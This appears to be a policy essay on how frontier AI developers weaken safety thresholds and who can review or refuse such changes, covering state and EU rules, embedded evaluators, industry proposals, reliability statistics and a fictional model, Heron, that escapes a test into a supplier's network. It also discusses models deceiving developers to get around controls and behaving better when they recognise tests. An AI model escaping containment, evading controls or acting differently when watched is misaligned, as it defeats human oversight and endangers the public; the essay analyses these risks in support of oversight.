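The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, contains its promise to halt development of a Critical model. The governance framework covers smaller disasters, from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but has no equivalent halt. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose risk is too high, and allows development to continue if the risk is acceptable. If OpenAI deleted the halt from the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had no legal duty to explain the deletion, because it has designated the governance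 framework as its official framework under Californian law. California could reply that the Preparedness Framework also sets out how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, so the duty applies to both.

Anthropic also has two documents. Mowshowitz complains that it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, which shows that a developer will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

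### Duties to publish, notify and review

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or judge whether the justification is adequate. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that invented a justification could be violating it, but a weak justification is enough if it is honest.

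The requirement should still improve on past practice, since Zhu found many material changes that developers did not mention in their own accounts. But the developer is the first to judge which changes are material.

Companies voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they updated their frameworks. They must also give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the update. The office therefore gets more detail than the public and usually gets it earlier.

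The AI Office cannot veto the new wording, but the Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself. If it has serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. This seems to be the strongest legal power any outsider has over these decisions. But this power applies to a model on the European market, not to the text of a policy, so a developer could weaken its framework and resume training long before the Commission had grounds to act.

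According to OpenAI, a developer also need not update a model's safety report under the code if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model already on the market. There must be no good reason to think the reference model's own risks are unacceptable. A developer should not be able to meet this condition by pointing to a careless competitor, which the competitor clauses in the companies' own policies allow.

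The two sets of rules differ most after an incident. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve physical injury or catastrophic harm, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody could fall outside the definition, and developers do not have to reconsider their thresholds even after a reportable incident.

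Under the EU code, a developer must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, such as a serious incident or near miss. The reassessment may lead to a stricter rule, a looser one or no change. A serious incident may also require a new safety report on the model. The duties to publish a changelog and notify the AI Office require only disclosure, not a review.

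New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model of published frameworks and incident reports, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. Audits could help enforce an existing framework, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own rules has no obvious grounds to object when the company lawfully weakens them.

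### Outside evaluators with desks in the building

So far, reviewers mostly see what the developer sends them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that these evaluators would check in detail whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to.

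On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may redact certain information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, METR can say so publicly without revealing the redacted contents, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

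These evaluators could see a relaxation while staff are still discussing it, even if it never reaches the published text. They could also see whether the engineers proposed a new test before or after the model failed the old one, but they cannot stop the change.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges also argues that METR isn't independent enough, because it had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

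Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which improve on the bare promise. The right to publish has some value, and people would notice if Anthropic expelled METR after an awkward finding. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, and they work for an agency that can give the bank orders.

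METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) suggests a further limit on outside review. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because the company's remaining promise to delay depends on a threshold for automated research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

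It is unclear whether METR did this work under the October terms, and the stated reason may be sound. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei promised in September that the company would not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Readers can't check whether the company kept that promise. But METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

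Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but concluded that developers were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This makes thresholds harder to review, because the most commercially sensitive details of a model may also be the best evidence of what it can do.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match the commitment, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. METR and Redwood Research have since reported on their pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, but it is less clear how close OpenAI has come to providing permanent, employee-like access.

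### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models in training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

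The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

When a threshold changes, what the auditor assesses matters more than who appoints the auditor. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". If a developer lowers its filter's target from stopping 99 in 100 attack requests to stopping 90, a filter that stops 92 is operating as intended. A good auditor might mention that the standard had fallen, but the accord does not require the company to restore it. The board committee is better placed to object because it can ask why management wants a lower standard.

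By the start of December, Anthropic's arrangement with METR and its other evaluators was the clearest example of the third layer in operation. It is harder to establish what the other signatories have put in place.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise

On 30 November both companies proposed limits that would apply to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

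OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are planned from the start to rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and human abilities grow. In principle, this is healthier than a fixed limit that everyone expects a developer to abandon, because people could agree beforehand on what would justify each increase. The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he called on developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring needed before each threshold. OpenAI had no such agreed standard when Astra approached Critical.

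To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Suppose that the text has *N* pieces and that the model gave the piece which actually came next the probabilities *p₁, p₂, … p_N*. Then

*perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)*

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and a regulator would relax the cap by lowering that minimum.

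Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that developers already track, but it is hard to compare between companies. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity is 16. If another model splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is only 4, although both models give the whole word a probability of 1 in 16. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on which texts to use and keep them out of their training data.

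Pachocki has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom, a Greek technology site. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time as a first step towards a shared measure. Outsiders can't verify them, because they come from the company's internal code.

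Perplexity also measures general ability, whereas most current thresholds concern particular dangers. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without greatly improving its predictions of ordinary text. This is presumably one reason OpenAI wants other evaluations too, but it has not explained what should happen when perplexity and those evaluations give conflicting results.

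OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether developers can monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This is a sensible choice, but it is uncomfortable for OpenAI because the company released Astra after finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI does not specify in the post how well developers must be able to monitor a model for it to pass.

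Altman and Brockman's proposal is also vague about who would decide that a limit may rise. They write that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. They don't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

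If a limit can rise with confidence in the safeguards, it matters whose confidence counts. NASA's managers became more confident in the space shuttle's O-rings each time a flight returned safely. If developers assess their own safeguards, their confidence could grow in the same way and raise the limit.

Competing companies may not be free to settle this among themselves. Infobae reports that Amodei thinks some coordination on the pace of progress would require an antitrust exemption from the US government.

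### Amodei's proposal for an authority that can refuse

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few hours before OpenAI's post. He gives the power to refuse to public authorities. He accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five principles he wants in legislation:

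- Developers must assess the risks when they start training a new leading model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or authorised third parties must test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- Developers must accept independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
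- A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
- If a model reaches a certain level of ability without matching safeguards, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

The last principle would turn into law something close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February. An outsider would enforce it, and it would apply to every leading developer, which addresses the company's complaint that a careful developer who stops alone is at a disadvantage. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules.

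Amodei's outline is less specific about measurement than OpenAI's. It relies on capability levels and matching standards that somebody would still have to write. Only the waiting period is easy to measure, since anyone who knows when training ended can count the days. It is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei proposes.

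Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the biggest developers, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules in their own favour. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his verdict.

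Governments also relax limits under pressure. The Japanese health ministry raised the emergency radiation limit a day after the prime minister's office demanded it. But Le Pogam's objection is a better argument for making officials hear objections and publish their reasons, as the FDA did with natalizumab, than for leaving the decision to the companies. Companies face the same pressures and also have money at stake.

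Mowshowitz agrees with much of the plan but doubts that it would constrain developers, because the leading companies already test their models before release and a law that requires tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game. He asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough.

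Both proposals were still only proposals at the start of December, and neither gave anyone a new power to refuse a relaxation.

### A weakened cyber threshold, reviewer by reviewer

Suppose that Heron's fictional developer is based in California, sells in Europe, and has signed both the EU code and the White House accord. It has also copied OpenAI's amendment procedure and given evaluators access on the terms Anthropic uses.

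During training, Heron escapes from a test and gets into a supplier's network. Staff cut it off before it does any damage, and the developer halts training. The threshold is still "the model can break into a well-defended network without human help", and Heron has crossed it. An executive now proposes replacing "a well-defended network" with "a military network". Heron would then fall below the threshold, and training could resume without the missing safeguards. The incident exposed weak containment, which is not a reason for the change.

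Suppose that the executive makes the proposal on day 1, the chief executive adopts it on day 7 and training restarts on day 8.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | When | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advisers | The proposal and Heron's test results | From day 1 | None, but they can advise against it |
| Chief executive | The same, with the advice | By day 7 | Yes |
| Board | The new wording and the reasons | Possibly after day 7 | Yes, if it chooses to act |
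| Embedded evaluators | Most of what staff see | From day 1 | None, but they can publish |
| EU AI Office | The full new framework and changelog | By about day 14 | None over the wording; the Commission can restrict the model in Europe |
| Californian authorities and the public | The published framework and a justification | By day 37 | None; the state can seek a fine if the developer breaks its duties |
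| Accord's auditor | Whether the controls work as intended | At the next assessment | None |

Only the chief executive and the board can refuse the change. The evaluators could make refusal more likely by telling the board that the proposal appeared just after Heron failed, or by threatening to publish that fact. The AI Office could ask hard questions in the second week, but training would already be running.

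California gives a developer a month after the change to publish its justification. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, so a similar episode could be over before the justification was due. Publication would then come too late to prevent the restart, but it would still let customers, journalists and legislators respond, and the prospect of it might deter the chief executive.

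Even fewer people would review a relaxation that left the framework's wording unchanged. Suppose the developer raises its internal cut-off from five simulated networks to eight, so that Heron's seven no longer count. If the cut-off appears only in an internal test plan, the developer might decide that it has not modified its framework. It would then send the AI Office no update and publish no justification. The safety advisers would know about the change, and so probably would the embedded evaluators, who might be the only outsiders able to notice it.

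Under Amodei's plan, the developer would gain little by rewriting the threshold, because a public authority would apply its own standard to Heron and could keep training stopped until the safeguards were ready. Rewording would not help under OpenAI's plan either, because Heron's perplexity does not depend on how the developer defines a network. But if Heron had learned to hack mainly through reinforcement learning, its perplexity might never have reached the shared threshold.

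## Which reasons for relaxing a limit hold up

The people who relaxed limits in these cases gave five kinds of reason: nobody had measured the old limit, new safeguards had reduced the risk, an emergency had changed the trade-off, competitors were creating the risk anyway, or nothing had gone wrong so far. Most relied on more than one, so the table gives the main reason in each case.

| Case | Main reason | Evidence | Who decided | Who bore the risk | End date | Outcome |
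|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | New safeguards | Its own tests of Astra | OpenAI | Anyone its models might attack | None | A model in training reached the internet in September |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Competitors | A forecast of what careless rivals would do | Anthropic | The public | None | Too early to tell |
| Shuttle O-rings, 1981–86 | Nothing had gone wrong | Bench tests and safe landings | NASA managers | The crews | None | Seven deaths |
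| Volcanic ash, April 2010 | Old limit never measured | Past engine failures, and flights through desert sand | Regulators, once engine makers agreed | Passengers and crews | None | Britain later removed the ceiling |
| Fukushima workers, 2011 | Emergency | Doses that damage the blood | Health ministry, on the prime minister's office's demand | The workers | End of the emergency | Six workers exceeded the new limit |
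| Fukushima schools, 2011 | Emergency | The ICRP's range of 1 to 20 mSv | Education ministry | Children | End of the summer holidays | A lower target within six weeks |
| Natalizumab, 2006 | New safeguards | Trials, and re-examination of 3,116 patients | FDA | The patients | None | At least 873 brain infections, though most patients probably gained |

OpenAI, Anthropic and NASA each approved relaxing their own limits, but the airlines and Biogen needed a regulator's consent. Only the two Fukushima limits had an end date or end condition.

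### What each reason needs

Anyone who argues for relaxing a limit because it was never based on measurement has to show where the old figure came from and provide a measurement that supports the new one. The argument fails if the old limit did have a basis, as NASA's ban on O-ring damage did, or if harm begins below the new figure. Volcanic ash is the best example, because no test supported the old rule and the engine makers, who would have been blamed for a crash, accepted the new one. Even so, the chart behind the new 2 mg limit overstated engines' tolerance of ash by a factor of about ten.

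AI developers could justify relaxing almost any threshold by saying it was a guess, since most of their thresholds are. One sign that a developer is sincere is that it also re-examines the thresholds its models have not reached.

New safeguards are a good reason if someone other than their builder has tested them against the failure that occurred and others like it, and if the developer decided beforehand what result would be good enough. A second failure of the same kind refutes, at least in part, the claim that the safeguards work. OpenAI had one 23 days after it restarted its largest training run. NASA's case was worse, because the stronger leak test it cited as a reason to keep flying was itself damaging the seals. Natalizumab is the best example of safeguards justifying a relaxed limit, though they did not help quite as the FDA had planned. Nobody could show that the compulsory checks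 would prevent the brain infection, but the records from those checks were later used to identify which patients were most at risk.

Relaxing a limit in an emergency is legitimate only if it reduces the larger danger and there is no safer way to do so. The best example is the higher radiation limit for workers at Fukushima, which helped them bring the reactors under control. The higher limit for schools fails this test because it did nothing to control the reactors. An AI developer might claim that it needs a restricted model to defend hospitals against an attack already under way. That would justify using the model for the defence while the attack lasted, but not selling it afterwards.

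The argument from competitors needs more evidence than the other reasons, but so far it has been given the least. A developer would have to name a competitor that has released something comparable with weaker safeguards, and show that relaxing its own limit adds little risk compared with a fixed baseline. If it claims that staying competitive makes other developers safer, it should be able to name some that changed their behaviour as a result. The argument fails if no such competitor exists, or if other developers respond by relaxing their own limits. Anthropic rewrote its policy in anticipation of a situation that, by its own account, had still not arisen five months later. A forecast can justify preparing an exception, but it is weak grounds for dropping the general rule.

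A record without accidents is evidence of safety if there were enough trials, they resemble future use, and somebody would have noticed a problem. Airlines met the last condition because they had to inspect their aircraft after flying through thin ash. NASA's inspectors also checked for problems, but they found damage, so NASA's record was not clean.

### What one incident does to an estimate

Suppose that Heron's developer expects one training run in 1,000 to escape from its enclosure. It holds this estimate as firmly as if it had watched 1,000 earlier runs and seen one escape. To update the estimate, it adds the new evidence to the old:

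*estimated failure rate = (earlier failures + new failures) ÷ (earlier runs + new runs)*

If one of the next 100 runs escapes, the estimate rises to 2 in 1,100, or about 1.8 per 1,000. After 900 more clean runs, it falls back to 2 in 2,000, or 1 in 1,000.

The developer needs 900 clean runs to return to its first estimate, however firmly it held that estimate. If it had seen ten escapes in 10,000 earlier runs, the new escape would raise the estimate only to 1.09 per 1,000, but the developer would still need 900 clean runs to bring it back to 1 per 1,000. At that rate, each escape must be matched by 1,000 runs, and the developer has already done 100 of them.

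A two-week pause in training adds nothing to the count, because no training runs take place during it. Only what the developer repairs or tests in the meantime can change the estimate.

It takes far more runs without a failure to be confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 than to have 1 in 1,000 as a best guess. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how many for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They treated every possible failure rate as equally likely before testing. To be 99 per cent confident that the software failed less than once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), they needed 4,602 successes in a row.

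They also tried a second target, a 99 per cent chance that the software would handle the next 46 demands without failing, because a reactor's owner mainly wants to know whether the software will work in the coming years. This target again requires 4,602 successes if there are no failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeated the calculation for a more cautious assessor, who states only how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of three ranges and then assumes the worst within each.

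| Failures so far | Total demands needed for the first target | For the second target | For the second target, with a cautious assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The figures in the last column are much higher because the assessor claims to know less at the start. Salako and Muhammad found that under some starting beliefs, no number of successes after a failure would be enough. Two honest reviewers can therefore see the same incident and clean runs and disagree by a factor of ten about how much more testing a developer should do. They would have less to disagree about if the developer had set the target and the method before the incident.

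### When a developer may start the count again

After a failure, engineers repair the fault, and the developer wants to treat the repaired system as new. The regulator in the reactor case considered this cautious, because the software's earlier successes would not count and it would have to pass the full test again.

Littlewood and Wright showed that starting the test afresh can be the lenient option, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. If the software fails on demand 1,000, meeting the first target takes another 5,635 successes when the failure is counted, but only 4,602 after a fresh start. A fresh start is stricter only if the failure comes after demand 2,033. Under the second target it is never stricter, because counting the failure makes the next test longer than the original even if the failure came on the last demand.

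They gave no credit for the repair itself. Engineers rarely know what share of all possible failures a fault would have caused, and it may have been tiny. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which they acknowledged their model does not cover. Both points apply to an AI developer that closes the network route through which a model escaped, since nobody knows how many other routes there are and the fix itself could introduce a new fault.

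Systems do change, though, so a fresh count of failures and clean runs seems reasonable if the engineers know why the failure happened, can reproduce it on the old system, and find that neither the original attack nor variations of it succeed on the new one. The change should also be large enough that the old clean runs no longer describe the system. The developer then has to discard those runs along with the failure, because dropping only the failure would be making an excuse.

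A developer that restarts a test after every failure can eventually pass by luck. Suppose the test requires 300 clean runs in a row, and the system's true failure rate is one in 100 runs. Each attempt has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developer's repairs between attempts make no difference, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is about 63 per cent.

Some evidence still applies after a complete redesign, because the same people usually build and check the new system. After Challenger, NASA was entitled to restart the failure count for the redesigned booster joint, but it had less reason to disregard the record of its management, which later accepted foam damage much as it had accepted damage to the old joint.

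### What a clean record can prove

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate could be without making the clean record very surprising. If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

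*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A developer that has run 50 clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate as high as one in 17 uses, although the true rate may be much lower or even zero. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. Even if NASA had found no seal damage on any of those flights, the rule would have put the upper bound at about one loss in eight flights. Testing alone could hardly ever support aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, because it would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure.

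Drug safety staff use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in trials. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

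Natalizumab shows why the length of time matters. Before Biogen withdrew the drug, about 7,000 patients outside the trials had received up to three monthly doses. If all of them had stayed well, the rule would have put the risk below about 1 in 2,300. But the first two MS patients known to have developed the infection had each taken the drug for more than two years, so three months of good health would have shown almost nothing about the risk.

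### Why tests of AI models may prove less

The reactor's owner had a simulator that everyone accepted as a fair imitation of real emergencies, and those emergencies would be far enough apart to treat as independent. Developers of AI models seldom have either advantage, because they can't list everything customers will ask for, and attackers look for the requests that make a model fail.

Their test runs also tend to resemble one another. Suppose Heron's developer produces 3,000 runs by wording each of 50 scenarios in 60 ways. If Heron's behaviour depends on the scenario and hardly at all on the wording, the runs are closer to 50 tests than 3,000, and the upper bound is nearer 6 per cent than 0.1 per cent. Astra's contrasting results in OpenAI's and AISI's simulations showed that the choice of scenario can matter a great deal.

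How much the lack of independence matters depends on what else the assessor knows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that clean runs help an assessor only if other evidence rules out the unwelcome explanations for them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) analyses a setting in which doubts about independence hardly lower the assessor's confidence. An AI developer would have to show that its tests resemble that setting, which is difficult when nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does.

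Unlike reactor software, AI models can also sometimes tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records from tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

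A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose Heron recognises 80 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 60 of 300 clean runs then show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about real use.

The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between a model suspecting that its abilities are being tested and suspecting that its safety is, and links suspicion of an ability test to complying with requests. So test awareness could in principle have made OpenAI's result for Astra look too good or AISI's look too bad.

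It is also uncertain how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not what they do unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues from the same year, who found that reasoning models act much the same when they mention being tested. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

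*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. That seems the right response when a test cannot show whether a model is aligned, and a developer cannot count such a test in favour of relaxing a limit. On present evidence, 3/*n* is best treated as the tightest bound that clean tests of an AI model can support, and the real bound is probably higher by an amount that nobody can yet calculate.

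### Whether relaxing a limit should need stronger proof than tightening it

Many people who work on safety think that relaxing a limit should require extra evidence. Part of their argument is that people who gain from relaxing a limit look mainly for evidence that it is too strict, as with Heron's test. If the evidence that reaches a decision-maker is one-sided, requiring more of it is a crude way to correct for that.

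The rest of the argument is about harm that nobody can undo. A developer that keeps training halted for an unnecessary month can restart it, but a developer that restarts too soon may have no second chance. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *H* be the harm if the developer relaxes a limit and is wrong, and *D* the cost of keeping a limit that is stricter than necessary. Relaxing does more good than harm on average only if the developer's confidence that it is safe exceeds

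*H ÷ (H + D)*

If the harm equals the loss from delay, the developer needs to be just over 50 per cent confident. The developer needs to be 95 per cent confident if the harm is 19 times the loss, and 99.9 per cent confident if it is 999 times.

The same figure determines when to tighten. With a bar of 95 per cent, a developer should relax a limit only when it is more than 95 per cent sure that doing so is safe, and should restore the limit once its doubts exceed 5 per cent. On this view, relaxing takes much stronger evidence than tightening because the bar is high, and the bar is high because the limit prevents serious harm. The difference would disappear for a limit that caused as much harm as it prevented.

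Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the stricter position. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance on how far hazardous sites must reduce their risks, says that relaxing a control measure "will be exceptional". It might be acceptable, for example, if new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or if far fewer people are at risk. The first example is close to the argument that regulators made about volcanic ash. A competitor's carelessness or a few years without an incident would be a very different kind of reason.

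The reply is that *D* is often larger than cautious people assume. Limits that are too strict can kill people, as evacuation did around Fukushima, and withholding natalizumab would have left some patients more disabled. HSE also recognises in its guidance that a precaution can move risk to somebody else. For example, storing a dangerous substance in drums instead of in bulk makes the neighbours safer but endangers the workers who change the drums.

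Strict limits can also prevent people from learning, since records like natalizumab's exist only if someone takes the risk. Where the first failure could be a catastrophe, developers can still learn from smaller steps, such as running a model in isolation or giving it to a few vetted users. A rule that also forbids these steps may delay that learning.

Of the harms that an overly strict limit can do, lost credibility is the hardest to measure. People may ignore a rule they regard as absurd, or abandon it in a hurry. The complete ban on flying through ash lasted less than a week once it closed most of Europe's airspace. If relaxing a limit is very difficult, developers also have a reason not to adopt strict limits. They may hesitate to stop training after an incident if they expect to need months of proof before they can resume.

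These costs justify estimating *D* honestly and making precautionary halts easy to start. They are a weak reply to the argument from pressure, because a developer that wants to resume will usually estimate *D* itself and include its own lost sales. Natalizumab's patients could weigh both sides for themselves, but the people whom a restarted AI model might harm have no part in the decision. A stronger burden of proof is easiest to defend in that situation, and the burden should be heavier still if the developer also judges whether it has met it.
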